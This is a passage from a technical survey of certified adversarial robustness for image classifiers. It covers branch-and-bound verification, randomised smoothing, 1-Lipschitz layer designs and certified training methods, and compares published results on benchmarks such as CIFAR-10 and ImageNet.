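The choice of which neuron to split does not affect correctness, but it can greatly change the number of branches. In the two-input network the choice makes no difference, because exchanging x₂ for −x₂ swaps the neurons. In a larger network, splitting some neurons can remove more error than splitting others. For a neuron with limits −2 and 2, the triangle overshoots by as much as 1, at z = 0. With limits −0.1 and 2, the overshoot is less than 0.1, so splitting that neuron can remove little error unless it has a large weight in the margin.

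A widely used rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest score. Computing the actual improvement for every candidate would be more reliable but far too slow. As a compromise, Filtered Smart Branching takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes bounds for the branches each would create, and picks the neuron with the largest improvement. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network, which operates on connected nodes, to choose the neuron. Wang and colleagues tested their verifier with both BaBSR and Filtered Smart Branching, since the bounding method works with any rule.

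A GPU is inefficient when it processes one small problem at a time, so Xu and colleagues split several neurons at once and bound many branches in parallel. Some of those branches may be unnecessary, but the higher throughput can compensate.

A verifier can also avoid splits by adding cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real input satisfies but that remove part of the relaxed region. For example, adding 2h₁ + 2h₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2ε at the start proves the two-input network robust at ε = 1 with one bound, where the search above needed five. GCP-CROWN, an extension of the CROWN family, obtains such inequalities from mixed-integer solvers, which generate them routinely, and includes them in its bound propagation. Li and colleagues describe this as a way of using multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. Each added inequality makes every later bound slower to compute,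 so it reduces the total running time only if it saves enough branches.

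## Certificates from random noise and from Lipschitz layers

The verifiers described so far take a trained network and trace a perturbation through its neurons. On large networks they become too slow or too loose. Two other families of methods change the classifier so that a certificate is easy to compute without working out which neurons are on or off. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

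### A majority vote under noise

Smoothing starts from any classifier F, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that F chooses most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every input value:

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr[F(x+\eta)=c],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability that F returns the winning class A on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up B. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the distribution of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so p_A and p_B cannot change much.

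A certificate has to hold for the worst base classifier that has these values of p_A and p_B. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies it. Class A loses votes fastest if F returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Let t be the distance from x to that boundary, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then p_A = Φ(t/σ). Moving x by a distance r towards the boundary lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and by the same reasoning B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead until the two shares are equal, which happens at

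$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This is the certified ℓ2 radius R, which Li and colleagues credit to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is about 0.64. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary has exactly these probabilities and changes its answer just beyond R.

The certificate covers G, and F may remain as fragile as before. The method uses only F's final predictions, so F can have any architecture. Doubling σ doubles the radius if the votes stay the same, but F then has to classify noisier images, so p_A falls.

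### The price of sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the verifier estimates it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it first classifies 1,000 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then classifies another 100,000, counts how many fall in that class and computes a lower confidence limit for p_A that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001. The verifier usually assigns all the remaining probability to B, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower limit in place of p_A. If the limit is below one half, the verifier issues no certificate.

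Sampling also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all n copies vote for A, the true p_A could still be slightly below 1. The confidence limit is the value p at which a unanimous vote would have probability 0.001, so pⁿ = 0.001 and p = 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Lower limit on p_A | Largest certifiable ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
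| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With the usual 100,000 copies, an image that F classifies correctly under every possible draw of the noise still gets a radius of only about 3.8σ. Using ten times as many copies raises that maximum by 14%. Below the maximum, sampling reduces the radius only slightly. If F classifies 99% of the copies as A, the lower confidence limit on p_A is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for an exact p_A of 0.99.

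Computing time is a bigger drawback. With smoothing, a network that classifies 10,000 images a second needs about ten seconds to certify one. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, consider smoothing unusable for real-time applications for this reason. The error probability applies to each image separately, so over a test set of 500 images, the expected number with an overstated p_A can be as high as 0.5.

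### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink with image size

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius, while most of the verifiers in the previous section are usually compared in ℓ∞. A perturbation that changes each of d input coordinates by at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. The last column of the table gives the smallest noise standard deviation σ that could reach the required radius if all 100,000 noisy samples were classified the same way.

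| Dataset | √d | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed | Smallest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 0.3 | 8.40 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | 388 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 388 | 8/255 | 12.17 | 3.19 |

On the 0-to-1 colour scale, noise with a standard deviation of 3.19 would swamp a photograph.

Replacing the division by √d with a better formula would not help much. Li and colleagues cite work showing that Gaussian noise with this conversion gives the largest ℓ∞ radii among the known options, and proofs that no method using only the class probabilities can certify large ℓ∞ radii in high dimensions. Their own measurements follow the conversion closely. With the same architecture and training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and 12.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which corresponds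 to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

More information about the vote can loosen the limit slightly. Li and colleagues split the 100,000 copies between two noise levels to measure how the vote changes with the amount of noise. On one CIFAR-10 model, this raised certified accuracy at 5/255 from 25.2% to 28.1%.

Smoothing is therefore competitive in ℓ∞ only at small radii. On Li and colleagues' leaderboard of published results, which closed in August 2022, a smoothed classifier has the highest certified accuracy (68.2%) on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, no smoothed classifier is among the top five.

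### One vote, three analyses

There are two looser ways than the Neyman–Pearson argument to turn votes into a radius. The first uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised computation can reveal about its input, to limit how far the probability of any output can change when the input moves slightly. That limit also applies to the vote. The second uses f-divergences, a class of measures of how different two probability distributions are. It bounds how far the vote could change given only the f-divergence between the two noise clouds, whereas the Neyman–Pearson argument uses the full shape of both clouds.

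Li and colleagues compared the three in one toolbox. They trained a Wide ResNet 40-2, a convolutional network, on noisy CIFAR-10 images and certified 500 test images at several ℓ2 radii.

| Analysis | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 34.2% | 14.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| f-divergence | 62.2% | 41.8% | 19.2% | 11.4% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 68.8% | 46.8% | 25.4% | 15.6% |

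At radius 1.0, certified accuracy ranges from 2.2% to 25.4% depending only on the analysis used. With a sample of 500 images, the standard error on a figure near 25% is about two points. That uncertainty matters less for comparing the analyses, because all three were applied to the same images and Neyman–Pearson gives at least as large a radius as the other two for the same votes.

Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *UniCR* by a different method. For a given noise distribution, they search numerically for the shortest perturbation that could overturn a vote, and compare its length with the radii given by published formulas. The Gaussian radius matched their result, while the differential-privacy radius was much smaller. The search takes less than ten seconds per image and works for noise distributions that nobody has analysed by hand. However, it would overstate the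 radius if it missed the shortest perturbation, so the certificates depend on how well the search converges.

Once the analysis is tight, training matters more. With Neyman–Pearson certificates on a ResNet-110, a deeper network, plain training on noisy images gave 22.4% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0, and adversarial training on noisy images gave 37.2%. Adding pre-training made no difference at that radius but raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73.0% to 81.8%.

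For ℓ1 perturbations, the choice of noise is important. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, was the early standard. At ℓ1 radius 1.0 it certified 20.8% of images with the differential-privacy analysis, 39.4% with a divergence-based analysis and 39.6% with Neyman–Pearson, so a better analysis could add almost nothing. Uniform noise raised the figure to 56.6%. Researchers disagree on whether ℓ2 allows a similar improvement. Hong and colleagues report noise distributions that beat the Gaussian, while Li and colleagues had seen no significantly better alternative.

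### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose that this holds for a network's vector of class scores in the ℓ2 norm. The margin between two classes can then change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector, as happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the winning class leads by M, no perturbation shorter than

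$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can close the gap. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general version, in which √2 becomes 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1. Once L is known, the certificate takes one run of the network and two subtractions' worth of extra work at most, and it is deterministic.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a simple upper bound on L. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1. In the two-input network of the previous section, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and stretches every vector by exactly √2. The margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ contributes another factor of √2, so the constant of the margin as a function of the input is at most 2. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore 2.5/2 = 1.25, which is exact because the margin is zero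 at (1.25, 0). The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 1.25/√2, or 0.88, slightly better than CROWN's 0.83.

In ordinary networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the constant of the whole network. Suppose that one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100. Dividing the scores by 100 would reduce the product to 1, but it would also divide every margin by 100, so the certified radius would stay the same. The overestimate accumulates over many layers. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the product of spectral norms certified no images on any of 14 CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

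The constraint must therefore be applied during training, so that the network learns large margins while its Lipschitz constant stays fixed. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certificate is M/√2.

### How to build a 1-Lipschitz layer

For a fully connected layer, an orthogonal weight matrix is the natural choice. It preserves the length of every vector, so the layer has Lipschitz constant 1 and its output changes as much as the constraint allows. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. A convolution applies one small block of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image, and because these positions overlap, an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal layer.

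Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal weights to the training objective is easy, but Brau and colleagues point out that it only brings the weights close to orthogonality. A layer that is only nearly 1-Lipschitz does not support the certificate. Most methods instead train free parameters and convert them into weights that satisfy the constraint exactly or up to a small numerical error. Prach and colleagues compare seven of these methods.

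| Layer | How it limits the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| AOL | divides each column of the weight matrix by a factor that reflects its overlap with the other columns |
| BCOP | assembles the kernel from several small orthogonal matrices |
| Cayley | turns a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, separately for each spatial frequency |
| LOT | turns any invertible matrix V into the orthogonal matrix V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), again for each frequency |
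| SOC | applies the exponential of a convolution, which is orthogonal if the convolution satisfies Aᵀ = −A |
| CPL | subtracts a scaled correction from the input: x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) |
| SLL | uses the CPL form with AOL-style rescaling in place of the spectral norm |

CPL is easy to check with a single input x and a single weight w. When the ReLU is off, the output is x, so the slope is 1, and when the ReLU is on, the slope is 1 − 2w²/w² = −1. In both cases, the change in the output is the same size as the change in the input.

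The layers come from separate papers with separate experiments. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduced AOL, and *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced SLL. The CPL paper, *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), retrained the main competing methods but copied the numbers for an improved SOC from the paper on that method, because the improved SOC's code was not yet public.

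### Seven layers in one code base

Prach and colleagues tested every type of layer with the same architecture, loss function and optimiser. They used four model sizes, from about 1.5 million parameters (XS) to 100 million (L), and four datasets. One of the datasets, Imagenette, contains images from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, cropped to 256 by 256 pixels. All networks used the MaxMin activation because ReLU limits what a 1-Lipschitz network can represent. MaxMin takes numbers in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair.

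The researchers fixed training time rather than the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Each network trained on one GPU for as many epochs as fit in 2, 10 or 24 hours. For most settings, the researchers tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs and used the best one for the longer runs as well. The table gives certified accuracy after 24 hours of training at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, for the best model size in each case.

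| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours (CIFAR-10, size M) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

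SOC leads on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. The differences are modest, with about five points between first and last on CIFAR-10. Each result is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs, so a one-point gap, such as the one between SOC and CPL on CIFAR-10, is weak evidence that one method is better.

The methods rank differently under a common budget than in their original papers. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) lists published CIFAR-10 results of 65.8% for SLL and 64.4% for CPL, both with 236 million parameters, but CPL is 2.4 points ahead under equal conditions. AOL's published result is 5.8 points better than BCOP's, but the AOL network had 136 million parameters and the BCOP network 2 million, and the two methods tie in the common code base.

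Training time also affects how the layers rank. On CIFAR-10, CPL's best model led SOC's by 61.6% to 60.3% after two hours, but SOC's led by 66.0% to 64.7% after ten. On Imagenette, BCOP had the worst result of any layer after two hours, 15.6%, but reached 80.1% after 24 hours, second only to CPL. Larger networks were not always better, because they complete fewer epochs in the same time. Size M usually did best.

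The methods differ more in computation and memory than in accuracy. An ordinary convolution with c channels (parallel feature maps) takes a number of operations proportional to c², but the weight conversions in AOL, BCOP and SLL grow with c³, and those in Cayley and LOT grow with c³ times the number of pixels. The largest LOT model did not fit into 80 GB of GPU memory. After training, the converted weights can be stored, so AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions, while CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer and SOC needs about a dozen.

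Prach and colleagues attribute the accuracy differences mainly to how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do so by construction, AOL and LOT start training close to that state, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. MaxMin tends to shrink the differences between inputs when it alternates with layers far from the identity, which leads to small margins. This explanation fits CPL and SOC well, but SLL should also benefit, and it scores lower than LOT on every dataset where both have results. Two other explanations, vanishing gradients and too few training epochs, had less support. Layers that can shrink a signal showed no sign of vanishing gradients, and slow layers such as SOC and LOT did well despite completing fewer epochs.

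Prach and colleagues recommend CPL when accuracy, time and memory are all considered, including for high-resolution images. They suggest SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the trained network must run fast. These recommendations are based on a single radius, 36/255, for which they tuned both the training settings and the loss.

### More capacity, more data and newer layers

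1-Lipschitz networks struggle to fit even their training data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) describes this as generally a bigger challenge than generalising to new images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) also find that the best methods tend to underfit, and argue that robustness requires more capacity and data than ordinary training does.

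In published CIFAR-10 results, certified accuracy is also higher for networks trained with generated images. A LOT network with 27 million parameters reached 64.4% at radius 36/255, while a later one with 5 million parameters reached 69.1% after training with additional images generated by a diffusion model. LiResNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network with 49 million parameters, reached 70.1% with generated images. A successor of the same size, with a different layer and a newer image generator, reached 78.1%. That 8-point gain is larger than the spread among the seven layers, but because the layer and the data changed together, it can't be attributed to either one alone.

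Later research has tried to reduce the computation needed to enforce the constraint. BRO, from 2025, uses the matrix I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reflects the input across a subspace, which preserves lengths. LipNeXt, from 2026, does without the conversion. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each gradient update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices, so they stay orthogonal. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a way to do this directly for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts the result by a pixel, and applies Rᵀ. A shift only rearranges numbers, so each step preserves lengths, and many such layers can cover as much of the image as a stack of convolutions.

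Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs and refer readers to the comparison by Prach and colleagues, which predates BRO and LipNeXt. It is still unclear how much of the newer layers' performance comes from the layers themselves and how much from scale and extra data.

Lipschitz networks can also certify ℓ∞ robustness directly, without losing a factor of √d. In one design, each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector, plus a bias, instead of the usual weighted sum. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by ε in ℓ∞ changes that distance by at most ε. A network of these neurons leads Li and colleagues' leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with 40.06% certified accuracy.

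### Certifying ImageNet models

Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that only smoothed classifiers could achieve any certified robustness on ImageNet. Their leaderboard lists certified accuracies of 45% at ℓ2 radius 1.0, 30.4% at ℓ2 radius 2.0 and 38.2% at ℓ∞ radius 1/255.

One ImageNet entry gives deterministic certificates. It replaces independent random noise with a discrete distribution constructed so that the verifier can compute the vote exactly, without sampling error. It certifies 49% of images at ℓ1 radius 1.0, against 55% for the best entry that uses random sampling.

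Hu, Zou and colleagues have since scaled Lipschitz networks to ImageNet with LiResNet (*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*), and LipNeXt extends the approach to billion-parameter models. Smoothing is therefore no longer the only option at ImageNet scale, at least for ℓ2.

The number of classes seems to limit certified accuracy more than the number of pixels does. In Prach and colleagues' runs, the best certified accuracy was 82.4% on Imagenette, whose images are larger than the usual ImageNet crops but belong to only ten classes. It was 21.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel images and 200 classes. The same ℓ2 radius is also a weaker requirement on a large image. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change 1,296 colour values by one 8-bit step each, which is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image but 0.7% of those in an Imagenette crop.

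Lipschitz methods also restrict the choice of architecture, whereas smoothing works with any classifier, including the transformers that now dominate much of machine learning. Attention, the central operation in a transformer, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its output can change at an unbounded rate, which means it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Substitutes with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

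## Training a network so that a verifier can certify it

Lipschitz networks get their certificates from constraints on every layer. Certified training keeps an ordinary ReLU network and changes the training objective to make the trained network easier for a verifier to certify.

Standard training does not optimise a network to be easy to verify. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how quickly IBP's intervals widen in an untrained network. A neuron with n inputs adds up n intervals, each scaled by the size of a weight, and the ReLU then halves the width on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by n/2 times the average size of a weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a common rule for drawing the starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Wide intervals leave many neurons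 unstable, which makes verification hard. Li and colleagues write that, on ordinary networks, verifiers either take a long time to run or return trivial bounds.

Adversarial training does little to make a network easier to certify. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports on a three-layer convolutional network trained on attacked MNIST images at radius 0.3. The network classified 91.0% of test images correctly under attack, but the best of five incomplete verifiers certified only 11.9%. With certified training, the certified share for the same architecture was between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the relaxation.

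### A computable worst case

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which can be written in terms of the margins mᵢ by which the true class leads each rival i:

$$\mathcal L(m)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_i e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

The loss falls as any margin grows. Ideally, robust training would use the margins at the worst input in the perturbation region, but finding that input is the hard part of verification. Adversarial training uses the margins at an input that an attack has found, so its loss is at most the true worst-case loss. Certified training uses a verifier's lower bounds on the margins, which makes its loss an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Gradient descent can minimize this upper bound directly because the verifier's bounds are formulas in the network's weights.

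The two-input network from the section on verifiers shows the difference. At ε = 1 its smallest margin is 0.5, so with a single rival class the true worst-case loss is 0.47. IBP's margin bound of −1.5 gives a loss of 1.70. An attack that reaches the input (1, 0) gives the true worst-case loss. But an attack that starts at (−0.8, 0) stays there, because both neurons are off and the gradient is zero. The margin at that point is 2.5, which gives a loss of only 0.08.

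### IBP training and its slow start

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of two losses,

$$L=\kappa\,\mathcal L(m)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L(\underline m(\epsilon))$$

where m contains the margins on the unperturbed image and m̲(ε) contains IBP's lower bounds on the margins at radius ε. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then slowly lowers κ, typically to ½, and raises ε to a target that may exceed the radius used in testing. In their ablation tests the gradual increase of ε was necessary.

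The method is fast because IBP is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training. An earlier certified method based on linear relaxation took two minutes.

IBP gives very loose bounds for ordinary networks, but training with IBP changes the weights so that the bounds become tight. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a mixed-integer solver on their IBP-trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images and the solver certified 32.0%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

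Shi and colleagues give two reasons for the slow start. First, the intervals explode in an untrained network. Second, the IBP loss pushes neurons to be always off, because such neurons have the tightest possible interval, from 0 to 0. If too many neurons are always off, the network loses capacity and gradients no longer pass through it.

Their remedy draws the starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the widening factor exactly 1. It also adds batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values entering the ReLUs, to every layer, and penalises wide intervals and unbalanced neurons during the warm-up. This cut training on CIFAR-10 to 160 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for an earlier recipe, and the network reached 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 8/255. However, dead neurons may matter less than this account suggests. On MNIST at radius 0.1,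 Mao and colleagues found that two later methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, left fewer neurons active than IBP did but still produced more accurate networks.

### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP takes the bounds on the hidden neurons from IBP and runs CROWN only for the final output. This usually gives a tighter bound than IBP with a moderate amount of computation, which grows linearly with depth rather than quadratically as in CROWN. A later refinement, loss fusion, bounds the loss directly instead of computing a separate bound for each class, which makes the method practical on datasets with many classes.

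CROWN-IBP refers to two procedures. One trains on the CROWN-IBP bound throughout. The other, the full method, shifts weight from that bound to plain IBP as ε rises, so training ends with IBP alone. On a five-layer MNIST network at radius 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues measured 70.5% certified accuracy without the shift, 77.9% with it, and 74.0% for IBP. The tighter bound thus seems to help more when training later shifts to IBP than when it replaces IBP throughout.

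### Losses that are no longer upper bounds

IBP and CROWN-IBP both minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. When the bound is loose, it penalises the network for errors that no permitted input can cause. Training removes this penalty by constraining the weights, which makes the network less accurate. Three later methods reduce the penalty by including an attack in the loss, but the loss is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

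SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP to a box of half-width λε around the point the attack found, where λ is a fraction below 1. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at each ReLU.

TAPS divides the network in two and uses IBP to propagate the input region through the first part, which gives a box of intermediate values. An attack then searches that box for the values that most increase the loss after the remaining layers. The box includes values that no input in the region produces, so the worst-case loss can be overestimated, but this error is partly cancelled because the attack may miss the worst values in the box. STAPS, a variant, starts from SABR's small box.

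MTL-IBP computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately and adds them with a fixed weight τ:

$$L=(1-\tau)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\tau\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The following values are for the two-input network at ε = 1, with λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1 chosen for illustration. TAPS switches from IBP to the attack just before the ReLUs. The true worst-case loss is 0.47.

| Training loss | Attack finds the worst point | Attack starts with both neurons off |
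|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| IBP | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SABR | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| TAPS | 1.70 | 0.08 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.60 | 0.24 |

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP train on losses that can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss. A poor training loss can lower certified accuracy, but it cannot produce a false certificate, because training only selects the weights. Once they are fixed, a sound verifier computes new bounds over the whole perturbation region without using the training loss.

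Mao and colleagues report that these approximations work better than true upper bounds, and their measurements suggest why. For each trained network, they estimated the ratio of the width of the exact output range to the width of IBP's range. At small radii, networks with a lower ratio had higher certified accuracy, though this pattern was much less clear at large radii. The best small-radius networks had ratios close to zero, which means that IBP's bounds on them are very loose and only a stronger verifier can show how robust they are.

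### The loosest relaxation trains the best networks

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether tight bounds help training, as one would expect if they help a verifier. They trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. One of the five, hBox, uses IBP's intervals for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear formulas for everything else. CROWN-IBP here means the version without the shift to IBP.

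Tightness was measured by running each relaxation on one ordinary MNIST network and plotting the percentage of images certified at each radius. The area under that curve, with percentages converted to fractions, is the average certified radius.

| Relaxation | Average certified radius, ordinary network | MNIST at 0.3, five-layer | MNIST at 0.3, convolutional | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
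| IBP | 0.007 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 0.018 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.022 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 0.030 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 0.034 | 57.3% | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP is by far the loosest relaxation, but it gives the best result in every column. hBox provably certifies every input that IBP certifies, so the weights that give IBP its highest possible certified accuracy would score at least as high with hBox. A perfect optimiser therefore could not do worse with hBox than with IBP, and hBox's weaker result must come from gradient descent failing to find good weights.

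The effect is less general than it appears in the table. The 74.0% listed for IBP on the five-layer network is the best of ten runs, which averaged 70.7%, while the other relaxations had one run each. CROWN-IBP's 70.5% is therefore close to a typical IBP run. IBP's lead on the convolutional network is more reliable, since its ten runs there averaged 86.1% and varied little. The ranking also depends on the radius. At radius 0.1 on the five-layer network, Fast-Lin reached 92.5% and CROWN 91.6%, compared with 89.5% for IBP.

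### Jumps and rough surfaces

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure of tight relaxations to two properties of the training loss, one of which is discontinuity. An example is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight to be learned. CROWN's rule for the lower slope switches from 0 to 1 at w = 0. The lower bound is 1 for w between −1 and 0, but drops to w as soon as w exceeds 0. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and its gradient points toward a larger w, even though reducing w to just below 0 would raise the bound to 1. hBox also jumps when a neuron changes from unstable to always on. IBP and Fast-Lin are always continuous.

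The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's and hBox's bounds change piecewise linearly. Fast-Lin and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and each further layer combines many such quotients. The resulting bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of hidden ReLU layers after the first. With four hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the worst-case degree is 5.4 billion. Actual degrees may be far lower, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

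The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately added jumps to IBP. The researchers widened the intervals before every ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that repeatedly rose and dropped back as the limits changed. The versions with jumps were always at least as tight as the constant one. With a maximum widening of 1, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images on average over four runs. The version with the fewest jumps certified 81.8%, so a few jumps were worth accepting for a tighter bound. The version with the most jumps certified only 57.0%, even though its bound was also at least as tight as the constant version's.

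None of the attempted repairs to the tight relaxations trained better networks than IBP. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes its original discontinuity but creates another where a neuron switches off. Removing that one as well makes the relaxation much looser.

Continuity and sensitivity explain why IBP performs best but not how the other methods rank. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it beats Fast-Lin, which has only one of these defects, in all three settings. Lee and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed an explanation that emphasised non-smooth losses. Jovanović and colleagues object that its theory assumes a kind of continuity that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack.

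### Training with tighter bounds

Smoothing the loss should help if its roughness is the problem. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with Gaussian noise added. In the one-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope at w = 0.1 from +1 to about −1.6, so an optimiser that maximises the bound now moves back towards the higher side of the jump.

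The average has no closed form for a real network, so two methods, PGPE and RGS, estimate its gradient. PGPE evaluates the loss at 256 noisy versions of the weights and uses the differences to estimate which direction lowers it. It doesn't need the gradient of the bound, but it is too slow for large networks. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy versions of the weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training.

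The complete verifier MN-BaB certified all the networks, so differences in the certified accuracies below come only from training. The networks share a small convolutional architecture. DeepPoly uses the same bounds as CROWN.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
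| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP performs best in every case, so its advantage does not depend on using the same relaxation for training and certification. With PGPE, DeepPoly does better than IBP at the two smaller radii but not at the larger ones. The comparison is not quite even, because PGPE started from adversarially trained networks.

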